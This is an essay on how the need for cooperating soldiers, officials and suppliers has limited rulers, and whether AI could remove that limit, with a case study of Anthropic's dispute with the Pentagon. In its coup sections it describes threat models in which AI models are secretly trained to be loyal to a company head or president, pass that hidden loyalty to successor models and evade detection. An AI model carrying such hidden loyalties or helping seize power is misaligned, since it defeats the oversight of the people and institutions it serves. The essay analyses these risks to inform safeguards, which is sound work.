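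The decline in army size is also weak evidence of how many people a ruler needs at home. According to the *Online Appendix for Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, the data cover troops for use against foreign enemies and leave out reserves and colonial troops. Mann notes that armies have usually been able to punish people over a much larger area than they could govern. The threat of a punitive expedition could make a distant province pay tribute, but controlling everyday life there required soldiers nearby. Missiles let a ruler punish people from farther away, but people are still needed on the ground to search houses and guard prisoners.

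### When soldiers refuse

A soldier who receives an order to fire on a crowd has to guess what the other soldiers will do. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, model this choice for anyone whom a ruler orders to carry out an illegal policy. The order carries a risk of later punishment:

Expected punishment = chance that the ruler falls × chance of being held to account × severity of the penalty.

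The harder a person works to carry out the order, the larger the penalty. The ruler is less likely to fall when the forces as a whole work hard.

A hypothetical soldier values the rewards of obedience at two years' pay and the penalty for taking part in a massacre at ten years' pay. If the ruler falls, half of those responsible will be punished. When nearly everyone obeys, the ruler has a 10% chance of falling, so the expected punishment is 0.1 × 0.5 × 10, or half a year's pay, and the soldier obeys. When most soldiers hold back, the ruler has an 80% chance of falling, so the expected punishment rises to four years' pay and the same soldier refuses.

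Both outcomes are stable, so a small event that changes what soldiers expect of each other can shift an army from one to the other. Dragu and Polborn suggest that well-known human rights laws could have this effect, because every soldier can learn from them which orders others are likely to resist. Their article shows that this is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. Soldiers have some reason to fear later trials. Greece prosecuted members of its military and police within two years of its return to democracy in 1974, but courts in Chile and Argentina began convicting hundreds of officials more than twenty years after military rule ended.

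People planning a coup also need soldiers to cooperate. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that officers try to join whichever side they expect others to join, so the outcome depends less on firepower or popularity than on who appears certain to win. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that plotters often seize the main radio station because a broadcast can persuade units across the country that the rest of the army has already agreed. Australian Outlook notes that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often.

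Singh's account helps interpret the failed coup in Spain in 1981. González de Lara and colleagues say that soldiers refused to support their rebellious officer, and link this to Spain's decision to keep a conscript army. But King Juan Carlos, the commander-in-chief, also appeared on television in uniform that night and ordered the army to defend the constitution. Senior officers who had been waiting to see what others would do then had good reason to expect most of them to stay loyal. The soldiers' views may have mattered less than González de Lara and colleagues suggest.

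The mutiny that brought down the Russian monarchy began among ordinary soldiers. On 26 February 1917, by the calendar Russia then used, men of the Volynsky regiment obeyed orders to fire on demonstrators in Petrograd, the capital, and killed dozens. That night Sergeant Timofei Kirpichnikov and other junior leaders agreed not to do so again. In the morning the men killed their commander and ran to neighbouring barracks to bring out other regiments, because a unit that mutinied alone could expect the firing squad. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *The February Revolution* (1981), gives estimates of about 10,000 soldiers in revolt that morning, 67,000 by the evening and 170,000 on 1 March. Nicholas II abdicated the next day.

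Many of these soldiers had probably disliked their orders before the mutiny, and they refused once they knew others would too. To prevent such a revolt, a ruler has to stop people from finding out how many others agree with them, which was much of what informers did.

### Why so many watchers did not save East Germany

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, kept watch on East Germany's population of about 16.4 million. The historian Jens Gieseke, in *The History of the Stasi* (2014), counts 91,015 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 people. The Soviet KGB had roughly one for every 600. Historians disagree about how many unofficial informers the Stasi also had. Helmut Müller-Enbergs estimated 189,000, which would mean that about one East German in 60 worked for the Stasi in some way. Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argues for a figure nearer 110,000, partly because the higher one includes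 people who only lent the Stasi their homes for meetings. Even his figure would mean that about one in 80 worked for it.

Surveillance took so many people because officers had to recruit informers, meet them in secret, write up what they said and file it by hand. For decades this surveillance helped keep opposition small, because anyone starting a group had to assume that one of its first members might be an informer. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Now Out of Never* (1991), argued that people under communist rule hid their real opinions so well that neither the government nor its opponents knew how many wanted change.

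The Stasi could discover unrest more easily than the regime could decide how to respond. In August 1989 its minister, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether a rising like that of June 1953 was about to break out. One of them assured him that it was not, because they were there to prevent it. Soviet tanks had crushed the 1953 rising, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept the Soviet troops in East Germany in their barracks, so the regime had to rely on its own forces.

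On 9 October about 70,000 demonstrators marched in Leipzig. The authorities had assembled several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen there, though some militiamen had stayed away. Local party leaders asked the leadership in Berlin for instructions, received no clear answer in time and pulled their forces back. People who had been afraid to confide in a neighbour could now see tens of thousands of others in the street, and two weeks later the crowd was several times larger.

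In December 1989 citizens began to occupy the Stasi's regional offices. Its officers had weapons but did not fire. By then they could expect to live under a different government, which might punish anyone who had killed for the old one. The Stasi had been good at keeping citizens from coordinating, but it still depended on its own members believing that the regime would last.

### Stalin's and Mao's willing enforcers

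Stalin and Mao depended on far more people than the East German leaders did, and those people carried out far worse orders. The Soviet police recorded about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. Moscow sent each region a quota of people to arrest and shoot, and many regional police chiefs asked for higher ones. In China, the economists James Kung and Shuo Chen found that career incentives made the famine of 1959–61 worse. Provincial leaders one promotion away from full membership of the party's Central Committee took more grain from the peasants than full members did.

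Dependence on people therefore limits a ruler only when those people are willing to refuse and can expect enough others to join them. Stalin's police had little chance of finding out whether others would join them. If an officer suggested resisting a quota, his colleague could report him and might win promotion for it. The purges opened many senior posts to younger people, who owed their careers to Stalin. He also had Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov, two successive heads of the secret police, shot without provoking a revolt by their subordinates.

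Ma and Rubin's model allows for both regimes, even though neither ruler could bind himself and both built large administrations. The collector in the earlier example refused to serve because he could expect 100 taels in another occupation. If leaving the emperor's service meant being sent to a labour camp, he would accept much less, and the emperor could monitor him without losing him. A ruler who controls nearly all jobs and housing can make officials stay on terms they do not trust. Ma and Rubin warn that an absolute ruler with good monitoring may be worse for everyone, and they see weak administration as one reason Chinese emperors were milder than totalitarian rulers.

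Terror did weaken the state. Stalin's purge of the army removed many of its experienced commanders shortly before the Second World War. Mann judges that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power, and that neither mobilised its society in that war as fully as Britain did.

Even Mao's forces sometimes refused orders when they already had their own organisation. In July 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, soldiers in Wuhan joined a local mass movement in seizing an envoy from Beijing who had condemned the movement. Mao, who was staying in Wuhan, flew to Shanghai. Beijing soon regained control and dismissed the regional commander, whose troops had acted without support from other regions.

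## The case that AI frees a ruler from needing people

Soldiers and officials could limit a ruler only because nobody else could do their work. Several writers argue that AI could do that work, which would free rulers from this limit. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the argument to seizures of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* applies it to a slow loss of influence that nobody has to plan. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies it to dictatorships in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" (published 26 January 2026, according to Fortune, 2026).

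Their shared argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rulers have needed many people to cooperate.
2. Those people could refuse, which restrained the rulers.
3. AI will be able to do their work.
4. Developers can make AI obey one person or a small group.
5. A ruler with such AI is therefore free of the restraint.

Forethought writes, "Today, even dictators rely on others to maintain their power." Soldiers have to fight, civil servants have to carry out policy and workers have to keep the economy running, so power is spread across society. Amodei argues that present-day autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He expects an autocracy run with AI to have no such limits.

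The argument also applies to the close allies whose loyalty a dictator has to buy. Forethought suggests that a coup leader could start with human supporters and later replace them all with AI, which would leave him with nobody to reward.

History supports the second premise only in part. Refusal to obey brought down Nicholas II, but many of Stalin's regional police chiefs asked for higher execution quotas. A ruler with such willing enforcers would gain little obedience by replacing them with machines, although he would no longer have to purge anyone. AI could remove a much larger restraint in established democracies. Forethought explains that coups are rare there because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

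### A coup without soldiers

The argument about coups that Forethought published in April 2025 depends on AI far more capable than any that existed then. The AI would have to surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, running a government, persuading people and attacking computer networks, and control robots that could replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought notes that experts disagree about whether and when such AI will exist, but that many researchers and industry leaders think it plausible within five or ten years.

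Forethought estimates that one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of such AI by 2030 if the AI used computation as efficiently as a human brain. Each copy could work day and night, about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. If the AI were a thousand times less efficient, the same chips would do the work of 5 to 50 million people, still more than serve in any army. Software would need robots to do physical work such as guarding a prison. Forethought cites a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1.

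A head of state could insist that military AI obey him. Forethought calls this "singular loyalty" and does not expect it by default, because people would look closely at any AI that an army used. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so the demand would sound reasonable, and a threat of war could rush the decision. The rules are also hard to write. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train combat robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI, Davidson said that a robot army loyal only to the American president would go against the spirit of the Constitution, but that he could not be confident the text forbade it.

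The head of an AI company would have to hide his models' loyalty to him. Once AI had replaced the company's engineers, he could order it to train the next generation of models to serve him secretly. Those models would train their successors in the same way, and the armed forces would eventually buy AI with the same hidden loyalty. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that he knew of no case of an arms maker staging a coup with its own weapons. An arms maker would have needed soldiers to use them and would have had to conspire with the army's other suppliers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a company whose AI designed all of an army's weapons would not need other suppliers' help.

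Even so, Davidson thinks a company would face a harder technical task than a president. It would have to keep the model's loyalty secret for years, because someone with a new test could find it in an old copy of the model. It would also have to build hidden control into hundreds of different military systems while the armed forces looked for that kind of sabotage.

A few people with sole access to the most capable AI might not need the army's machines, because they could build their own. Building a private army today takes many workers and a long time, so others would notice. With automated laboratories and factories, far fewer people would see it happening. Sole access could also help with an ordinary coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military consults and use it, rather than a seized radio station, to tell everyone at once that the coup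 has broad support.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from what citizens supply to the state, and makes an argument that does not involve anyone plotting to take power. Citizens pay taxes, staff the army and police, write the laws, interpret them in court and decide how strictly to apply them. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers encouraged states to pay for schools and extend political rights.

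AI could take over this work one office at a time. A ministry might automate because machines cost less than clerks, and an army might do so because rival armies were automating. If AI produced most of a country's income, the government could tax that income instead of wages and might come to resemble a state that relies on oil revenue. Police with AI might predict a protest and stop it before it grew. Laws drafted by AI could become so complicated that people would need AI to understand them.

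Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. They would also lose less by ignoring voters. A government that abolishes a civil liberty today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and resignations among the officials who have to enforce the change. Those risks would matter much less to a government that no longer needed workers, taxpayers or officials.

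*Gradual Disempowerment* attributes a government's motive for abolishing the liberty to competition, since a lower cost alone does not explain why it would want to. States that kept people in charge of defence or administration might fall behind those that did not, and companies that profited from automation would lobby for more of it. Both pressures already exist. However, the paper proposes ways to measure people's influence but does not yet measure it, so it cannot show how strong these pressures are compared with the habits and institutions that resist them.

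### Who would gain control

A coup and a slow loss of influence call for different safeguards. Dividing command of an army's robots among several officers would make a coup harder, but it would do little for voters whose taxes and labour the state no longer needed. A law that kept people in most civilian jobs might preserve voters' influence for decades, but it could still leave the country open to a coup if the army automated first.

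Forethought expects a person or a small group to take power. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that politicians may lose control along with citizens, and that AI systems may make decisions too quickly for anyone to supervise. No small group would have gained control, so this would not be a concentration of power. A president would depend on systems he did not understand instead of on his officials. The paper therefore makes a better case that ordinary people could lose their influence over the state than that a ruler would gain from it.

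Some leaders take power deliberately but slowly. Davidson gave AXRP the example of Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades before its government removed the checks on its power. By 2020 most observers considered the country authoritarian. AI could make this easier even without robots. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use. With cheap AI labour, a leader could search every opponent's tax returns for mistakes and prosecute only opponents for them. AI could also replace officials whose job is to restrain the leader, such as the staff of an electoral commission.

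Forethought thinks the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI are leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Amodei, who is concerned with repression and conquest as well as coups, worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies with advanced AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and lastly AI companies. He ranks companies last because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, though he admits that the subject is awkward for him because he runs an AI company. Davidson's points about secrecy also suggest that a company would find a coup harder than a government would. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very large risk because their leaders have already taken half or more of the steps towards unchecked power.

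### Votes, courts and rivals

If soldiers and officials could no longer refuse orders, they could not restrain the ruler, but voters, judges and rival elites still might. The conclusion that nothing would restrain him follows only if these other checks depend on the same soldiers and officials.

Courts depend on other people to carry out their rulings. A judge who finds an arrest unlawful needs a jailer to open the cell. Forethought gives the example of a supreme court that claims the powers of the president and the legislature without any legal basis, and says the armed forces would probably not support it. Elections also depend on other people. A president who loses has to leave partly because soldiers and civil servants start taking orders from the winner. If machines did those jobs and obeyed only the old president, he could stay in office after losing.

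But developers could also build machines that obey the courts. Amodei argues in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to senior officers. Forethought recommends that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. It also suggests, more tentatively, that only human soldiers should deal with an uprising at home. A court might then have more power than it has now, since a well-designed machine would follow its orders even if the president threatened to dismiss anyone who obeyed them. The fourth premise is only that developers can make AI obey one person. Whether they do is a political decision, which people will make while rulers still need them.

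A leader who wanted power could try to remove these safeguards. Forethought replies that he could not remove all of them alone. For example, a government cannot rewrite an AI company's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would resist changes that weakened them. Forethought also expects many leaders to be opportunists, who would seize power only if they found it easy. But a government can change vendors, as the Department of Defense could in its dispute with Anthropic, so terms of service would restrain a government only if every capable supplier insisted on similar ones.

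Retired people are evidence against the claim that voters need economic or military leverage. They do little paid work and do not serve in the army, yet many democratic governments carefully protect their pensions because they vote. A defender of the claim could answer that their votes count only because working people still run the state and would object if it ignored an election. Nobody can test this answer yet, because no state has run without workers who could object.

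Rival elites are harder to dismiss as a check on a ruler, because they have money, companies and perhaps AI of their own. Forethought accepts that if everyone had access to the most powerful AI, different groups could keep each other in check, and a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. Davidson told AXRP that good AI might not help opponents if the president already controlled the robots. The opponents could use their AI for advice but could not install it in the government's machines.

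Amodei doubts that a balance of power between countries would protect the people in them. Several countries with advanced AI might be unable to defeat one another, yet each could still repress its own population. Rivals can limit a ruler's power, as the great families of Venice limited the doge's, without replacing the protection that ordinary people lose.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the economy, the state and culture may not check one another, because harmful influence can spread between them as easily as good influence. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its wealth for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. An attempt to repair one part of society can also weaken another. If AI took most jobs, the government could tax AI companies and give the money to citizens. But citizens would then depend on the government for their income, and it would no longer need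 them for tax revenue. These examples show that checks and balances could fail, but not that they would all fail together.

### How much automation it would take

Machines could weaken people's bargaining position before replacing anyone, because the cost of a replacement caps what people can demand. Suppose 1,000 soldiers earn 10 million crowns a year in total, and machines could do the same job for 15 million a year. The soldiers can demand up to 5 million more. If the machines' yearly cost falls to 11 million, the soldiers can demand only 1 million more, even if the ruler never buys a machine.

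Actually replacing people with machines works differently. For example, a ruler might have a force of 1,000 and be able to crush a protest only if at least 800 obey. Machines always obey, but people may not. The table shows how many of the 1,000 would obey under different assumptions.

| Share of the force that is machines | 30% of the people refuse | All the people refuse | All the people refuse, and the machines cannot run without them |
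|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 820 | 400 | 0 |
| 80% | 940 | 800 | 0 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a ruler needs 80% of his force to obey before he can crush a protest, and 30% of his soldiers refuse, he can crush it once machines make up a third of the force. If all the soldiers refuse, machines must make up 80%. In both cases, each machine that replaces a soldier adds a little obedience, but the ruler cannot crush the protest until he reaches the 80% threshold. If the machines cannot run without human mechanics, automation does not help him until it replaces the last mechanic. Until then, a handful of mechanics can stop the whole force, which the same number of soldiers could not have done.

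A coup might need far less automation. Davidson told AXRP that it would be enough for 10% of an army's AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotters, if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He agreed that plotters with a third of an army would lose to the other two-thirds if those soldiers all knew they were on the same side. A defence system that resisted an illegal order would therefore be much safer than one that only declined to take part.

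Governing a country after seizing it takes many more people. Davidson mentioned a coup in Ghana after which widespread discontent led the country back to more democratic government. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who would not cooperate. But that would mean automating ports, farms, hospitals and power stations as well as part of an army. There could therefore be a period when a small group could seize a country but not yet run it without its people, who would still have some bargaining power. The length of that period would depend on how quickly automation spread from the armed forces to the rest of the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists the thresholds beyond which people lose their influence among the open research questions.

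## The case that AI's material needs give others a hold over its user

A ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with machines would still need chips, electricity and money, all of which other people control. The strongest form of the argument is that relying on a few dozen companies would make him easier to stop than relying on millions of people. Soldiers who want to refuse an order have to wait for others to join them, but the only company that makes a part can stop deliveries on its own. That company may also be in another country, where the ruler cannot arrest its directors.

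No single author appears to defend this whole argument, and its parts come from writers with other purposes. IAPS argues that states can control compute as they once controlled oil, but its subject is rivalry between states. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that regulators could use compute to govern AI developers. The socialist magazine Jacobin argues that local communities can use construction permits for data centres to win democratic control over AI. None of them shows that people who could cut off a ruler's supplies would do so on behalf of those he rules.

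### Who holds which part of the chain

The most advanced chips depend on machines that print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Sastry and colleagues note that they took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor could not quickly replace ASML.

TSMC, which uses these machines to make chips that other companies design, had 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts Samsung second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%. These shares cover simple chips as well as advanced ones, where TSMC's lead is larger. Its advanced production lines were also full, so it could have turned one customer away and sold the capacity to another.

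Nvidia designs most AI chips, but some buyers have an alternative. Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because it designs its own chips, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. However, IAPS points out that TSMC makes both Google's chips and Nvidia's. Both also need high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. A buyer with a choice of designers may therefore still depend on the same factories.

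Most AI developers rent their chips, so the head of an AI company who tried to seize power would be using computers that belonged to the company's competitors. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, which, like Google, develops competing models.

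Data centres also need electricity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the United States, electricity generally costs such a site less than 10% of its annual revenue. Doubling the price of electricity would cost the site $441 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, while a one-year delay would cost it about $550 million. These estimates depend on public data and contestable assumptions, but they show that the people who control the site's grid connection have a stronger hold over it than its electricity bill suggests.

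A utility that could delay a developer's grid connection by a year could demand concessions worth up to $550 million. If the developer could build elsewhere and lose only three months, it would concede no more than about $178 million. A developer can also build its own gas-fired generators, but it would then depend on its gas supplier. Some utilities keep a hold over the site after it opens. A 2025 Texas law requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets the grid operator have them cut off in an emergency.

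How quickly a refusal would affect someone already using AI varies greatly along the chain:

| Input | Who could withhold it | When the user would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML and the Dutch government, which licenses exports | After years, when factories need to expand |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC and the government of Taiwan | After months, when deliveries stop |
| AI chips | Nvidia, its few rivals and the US government | At the next purchase |
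| Rented compute | Cloud companies | Within minutes |
| Electricity | The utility and the grid operator | Within a few days, when backup fuel runs out |

The suppliers who could stop a ruler fastest are usually within reach of his police. A utility could shut down a surveillance system within days, but its managers live in the country and he can imprison them. Most rulers can't reach ASML's directors, but their refusal to supply a ruler would take effect too late to stop a coup.

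### Finding, denying and counting compute

Sastry and colleagues explain that compute is easier to control than the other things AI developers need, such as data, algorithms and skilled people, partly because large amounts of it are hard to hide. Their example is a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A machine containing eight of these chips uses 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 machines use about 25 megawatts before cooling, as much as many thousands of American homes. A building that uses this much power needs permits and cooling equipment, and satellites can usually see it.

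The owner of a chip can also deny it to others by disconnecting them, and two people cannot use the same processing capacity at once. By contrast, once someone has published an algorithm or stolen a model, anyone can copy it almost for free. Finally, inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, but they could not rate a country's engineers in the same way.

These properties help a regulator more than they help someone trying to stop a ruler. Satellite images of a data centre do not show what its computers are doing, so an interior ministry could rent them supposedly to process tax returns but use them to read private messages. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, which are much easier to hide than the thousands needed to train it. Specialised systems can need far less compute. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts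 the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-4. A ruler denied large data centres might therefore be unable to read everyone's messages but still be able to build autonomous drones.

A ruler could also use the same properties against his opponents, by finding their data centres and switching them off. Sastry and colleagues warn that control over compute could entrench authoritarian regimes. They wrote in 2024 that cloud companies did not appear to use their power for political purposes, but that this might change.

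### Investors and customers

The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on AI data centres in 2026, or 2% of national output, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined $725 billion. These four companies can pay for much of that spending from the profits of older businesses such as advertising and cloud services.

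OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund their AI work. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 compute budget. According to press reports, OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, which would not have covered even that year's compute. A company in this position needs continued funding from investors, who could in principle refuse to fund a leader who was misusing its models.

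The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 showed how investors might use this power. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its compute, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Microsoft and the staff had a hold over the company, but they used it to restore Altman against the board that was supposed to restrain him.

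Like Philip II's bankers, investors want their money back, and they may not care how a borrower uses his power as long as he repays them. A failed coup could destroy their investment, which gives them a reason to oppose it. But once they have put in tens of billions of dollars, cutting off the company's funding could also destroy their investment. They would lose their hold if the company earned enough from customers to pay for its compute.

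Customers have more varied interests than investors. They can put pressure on a company only if they learn of a plot in time and have a competitor to switch to. A hospital that uses the company's model could switch when it found out, but by then the company might no longer need the income.

### Coal, oil and data centres

Coal once gave workers a similar hold over governments. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that it helped workers win democratic rights in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Miners worked underground in small groups, out of their managers' sight, and a few railway lines carried the coal to cities, factories and ports. If miners, railway workers and dockers stopped work together, they could halt most of a country's economy. Mitchell argues that this threat was part of why governments and employers conceded voting rights,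 union recognition and social insurance.

Oil needed fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy. Underground pressure often brought it to the surface, where managers could watch the people handling it. Pumps and pipelines replaced many of the workers who had loaded and carried coal. Tankers could change course at sea, so a strike at one port or oilfield did less damage. In Mitchell's account, American planners encouraged western Europe to switch to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the coal unions.

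The contrast has exceptions. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers stopped most of the country's exports, and the shah fled in January 1979. Coal miners could also lose, as British miners eventually did. In 1972 their strikes caused power cuts, and the government met most of their demands. When they voted to strike again in 1974, the prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election and lost it. But by the time they struck in 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government had built up large stocks of coal at power stations, which could also burn more oil. Many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strike lasted a year without causing power cuts, and the miners went back without an agreement.

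A data centre can take thousands of people to build, but like an oilfield it needs few to run, perhaps a few hundred or fewer. Operators can also move many kinds of computing to another site, much as a shipping company can divert a tanker. But the data centre cannot move, and its electricity comes through particular lines and substations, as a power station's coal once came by a particular railway. Someone who controlled the substation would have a hold over the site similar to the one railway workers had at a junction.

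TSMC's factories are more like the coal mines. They employ tens of thousands of people, and a long strike there would affect almost every AI developer. But the miners who stopped Britain's coal lived under the government they wanted to influence. A factory worker in Taiwan would gain little by striking against an American president's surveillance of Americans. Even if AI needs as many workers as coal did, this helps people under an AI-enabled ruler only if the workers share their grievances.

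### Opposition to data centres

People who live near a data centre do live under the government that might use it. In April 2026 Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* described protests in Texas, Missouri, Georgia and Michigan by both conservative farmers and people on the left. It argued that a moratorium on construction was the only leverage that could force democratic control over AI. Legislators in at least twelve states had proposed statewide moratoriums, and dozens of cities, towns and counties had passed their own. Maine's legislature passed a statewide one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

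Some of this opposition has succeeded. Data Center Watch, a research project by the security company 10a Labs, counted $18 billion worth of American projects that local opponents helped to block between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $46 billion worth that they helped to delay. The blocked projects were worth less than 3% of what the largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026. The delays may matter more, given how much a company loses when a project is a year late.

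A developer that loses in one place can try another. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing land for the Project Blue data centre, after residents objected to its water and electricity use. The developer redesigned the cooling system to use less water and continued the project outside the city limits. A nationwide moratorium in the United States would be harder to escape, but companies could still build abroad. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay moves the United States from second to fifth place among the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

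Many opponents also want things a ruler could easily give them, such as quieter cooling fans, lower electricity bills or a share of the tax revenue. Jacobin hopes they will ask for more, and nineteenth-century miners did move from demands about pay to demands for political rights. But a moratorium cannot affect data centres that are already running. It also depends on local governments being able to refuse a powerful developer, and a ruler who had seized power could abolish those governments.

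### When a supplier refused the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tests whether an AI supplier can refuse a state. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, described how the dispute began on the podcast EconTalk (2026). In the summer of 2025, the department expanded its contract with Anthropic to as much as $200 million and accepted the company's bans on domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. That autumn, a newly confirmed official reviewed the contract and decided the department could not accept any such limits. Anthropic agreed to drop its other restrictions but kept those two bans.

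Anthropic seemed to be in a strong position, because Claude was then the only large language model available on the department's classified systems. The company was also refusing to supply a kind of labour whose scarcity had limited surveillance in the past. Ball explained that American agencies can legally buy location data collected by phone apps, but analysing it takes so much time that they have had to concentrate on a few important targets. AI could remove that limit by doing the work of millions of analysts.

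The department replaced Anthropic instead of conceding. By mid-March 2026 it had at least an agreement in principle with OpenAI. Ball said the agreement lacked the contractual limits Anthropic had sought, and that OpenAI intended to build safeguards into its system so the model could refuse requests for mass surveillance. These safeguards could still restrain the government, but only if OpenAI kept control of the system and was willing to enforce them.

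The government also tried to make refusal expensive. According to Ball, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which could have cut it off from many of its customers and suppliers. The actual designation barred contractors only from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic alleged in court that officials had also called its customers to encourage them to leave. When a company puts pressure on a state by withholding its product, the state can respond by trying to drive away the customers the company depends on.

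The company's legal position remains unsettled. The department had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, and Judge Lin's August ruling struck down only one of the designations. A September ruling upheld the other. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in that ruling that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block military tasks. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions but held that only its conduct mattered. On this reading, the government can treat a supplier's ability to enforce its own limits as a reason to exclude it.

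On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

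Anthropic's refusal made the department change supplier and spend months in court, but it did not give the company a veto over what the department could do with AI, whatever the court decides.

Microsoft had a similar experience in 2025. In August, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft, which said it did not look at its customers' data, investigated and then disabled some of the unit's services. By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere, and the paper's sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could withdraw its services, but it did so only after journalists had discovered what the unit was storing.

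### Chips that are already installed

A ruler who expects an embargo can stockpile chips, as Thatcher's government stockpiled coal. Suppose he starts with enough chips to watch his whole population, and a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year. After five years without deliveries, he has 59% of them left. But if better software cuts the computation needed for the same work by 30% each year, those chips can do about three and a half times as much work as the full stock did at first. He would need engineers or foreign models to get that software, but the falling cost of running AI of a given ability makes such gains plausible.

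The embargo would hurt him much more if he faced a foreign rival with modern AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. A state whose capacity stood still while a rival's grew at that rate would soon fall far behind. Suppliers of new chips therefore have a stronger hold over a ruler who wants to win an arms race than over one who only wants to control unarmed citizens.

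American export controls on China give some idea of what an embargo can do. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that their share had fallen. The controls do burden China, as IAPS argues, but China has responded mainly by developing its own chips and more efficient models. The United States imposed the controls to slow China's progress, so they do not test whether an embargo could win rights for Chinese citizens. They do show that a large state may spend heavily on replacing a supplier before it considers giving way.

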